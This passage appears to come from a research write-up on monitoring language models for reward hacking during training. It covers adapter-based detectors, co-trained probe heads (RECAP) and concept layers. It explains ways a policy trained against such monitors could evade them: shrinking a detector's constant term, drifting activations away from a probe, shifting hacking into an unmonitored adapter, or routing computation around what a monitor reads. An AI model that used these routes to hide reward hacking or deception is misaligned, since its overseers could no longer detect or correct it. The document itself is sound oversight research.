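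The guarantee covers only the adapters' total activity, not any particular reading. A reading's scale is arbitrary, so a monitor would need to track the size of what the adapter adds, which is |a·x| times the length of b. That size reflects everything the model has learned, including honest skills, so a penalty on it would hold back those skills as well as hacking. To single out hacking, a developer would have to fit a linear probe to readings like those from Ward and colleagues' reasoning adapter, and training could shift the readings away from the probe's direction. The guarantee also doesn't cover a hack that the original model already knew.

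GRAFT's own training does not optimise against the forget adapter and should, if anything, strengthen its response to flagged hacks. The monitor could fail if a developer later penalised the forget adapter's activity while the retain adapter was still learning, because the retain adapter could take over the hacking. Freezing the retain adapter would prevent this but also stop it from learning the task.

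If the reward for a low score can update the detector head, training can lower every score just by reducing the head's constant b, without changing the model's behaviour. Developers would have to prevent that reward from updating the head and its adapters. Even then, changes to the policy's other weights could still shift the activations that the head reads, as they do with an ordinary probe.

Continuing to train the detector on labelled examples might counteract this. Dingeto's method, RECAP, comes closest to testing the idea. It trains linear heads together with the model so that chosen facts about the text remain readable in the activations. In a 160-million-parameter model, newly fitted probes detected 64 chosen words with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. The heads had no detectable effect on the model's language ability. When Dingeto removed them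 and went on fine-tuning, the signal eroded within a few hundred steps, so the heads have to stay in place throughout training.

Dingeto also tested RECAP against an adversary. A second model described the tested model's activations in words, and the adversary replaced true words with false ones while keeping the description's quality score high. Probes on the RECAP model's activations still recognised the false words with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for probes on an ordinary model. However, the adversary could edit only the description, whereas a policy rewarded for low scores changes the activations themselves, which is a much harder test. The heads also guarantee only that information is present. Altering the activations that carried the chosen words barely affected the model's behaviour, and Dingeto notes that a model could route its computation around the part that a monitor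 reads.

Co-training is also limited in practice by its need for labels that cover the policy's latest answers, including new kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who could label those answers accurately could put the labels straight into the reward and would have less need for a detector. Heads can also fail unnoticed. One of Dingeto's heads, trained to detect 512 rare words, reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and only a newly fitted probe revealed that it had learned nothing.

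Running an activated adapter on a frozen copy of the model looks feasible. Oldfield and colleagues lost little accuracy when a model processed a slightly altered version of a conversation, and Obeso and colleagues' detectors worked well on text from other models. On a frozen copy, the adapter would avoid drift but be open to the same errors as any text monitor. If it read the policy's own cache instead, it would keep the newer information but be exposed to drift.

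Concept layers are probably the most vulnerable of these modules to this kind of training. The concept loss keeps each unit matched to its label, and developers may drop that loss during reinforcement learning. Information can also reach the output through unnamed units and leakage, so a penalty on a unit called "deception" could lower the unit's score without making the model more honest. Keeping the concept loss on, with new labels for the policy's own answers, would at least make this harder.
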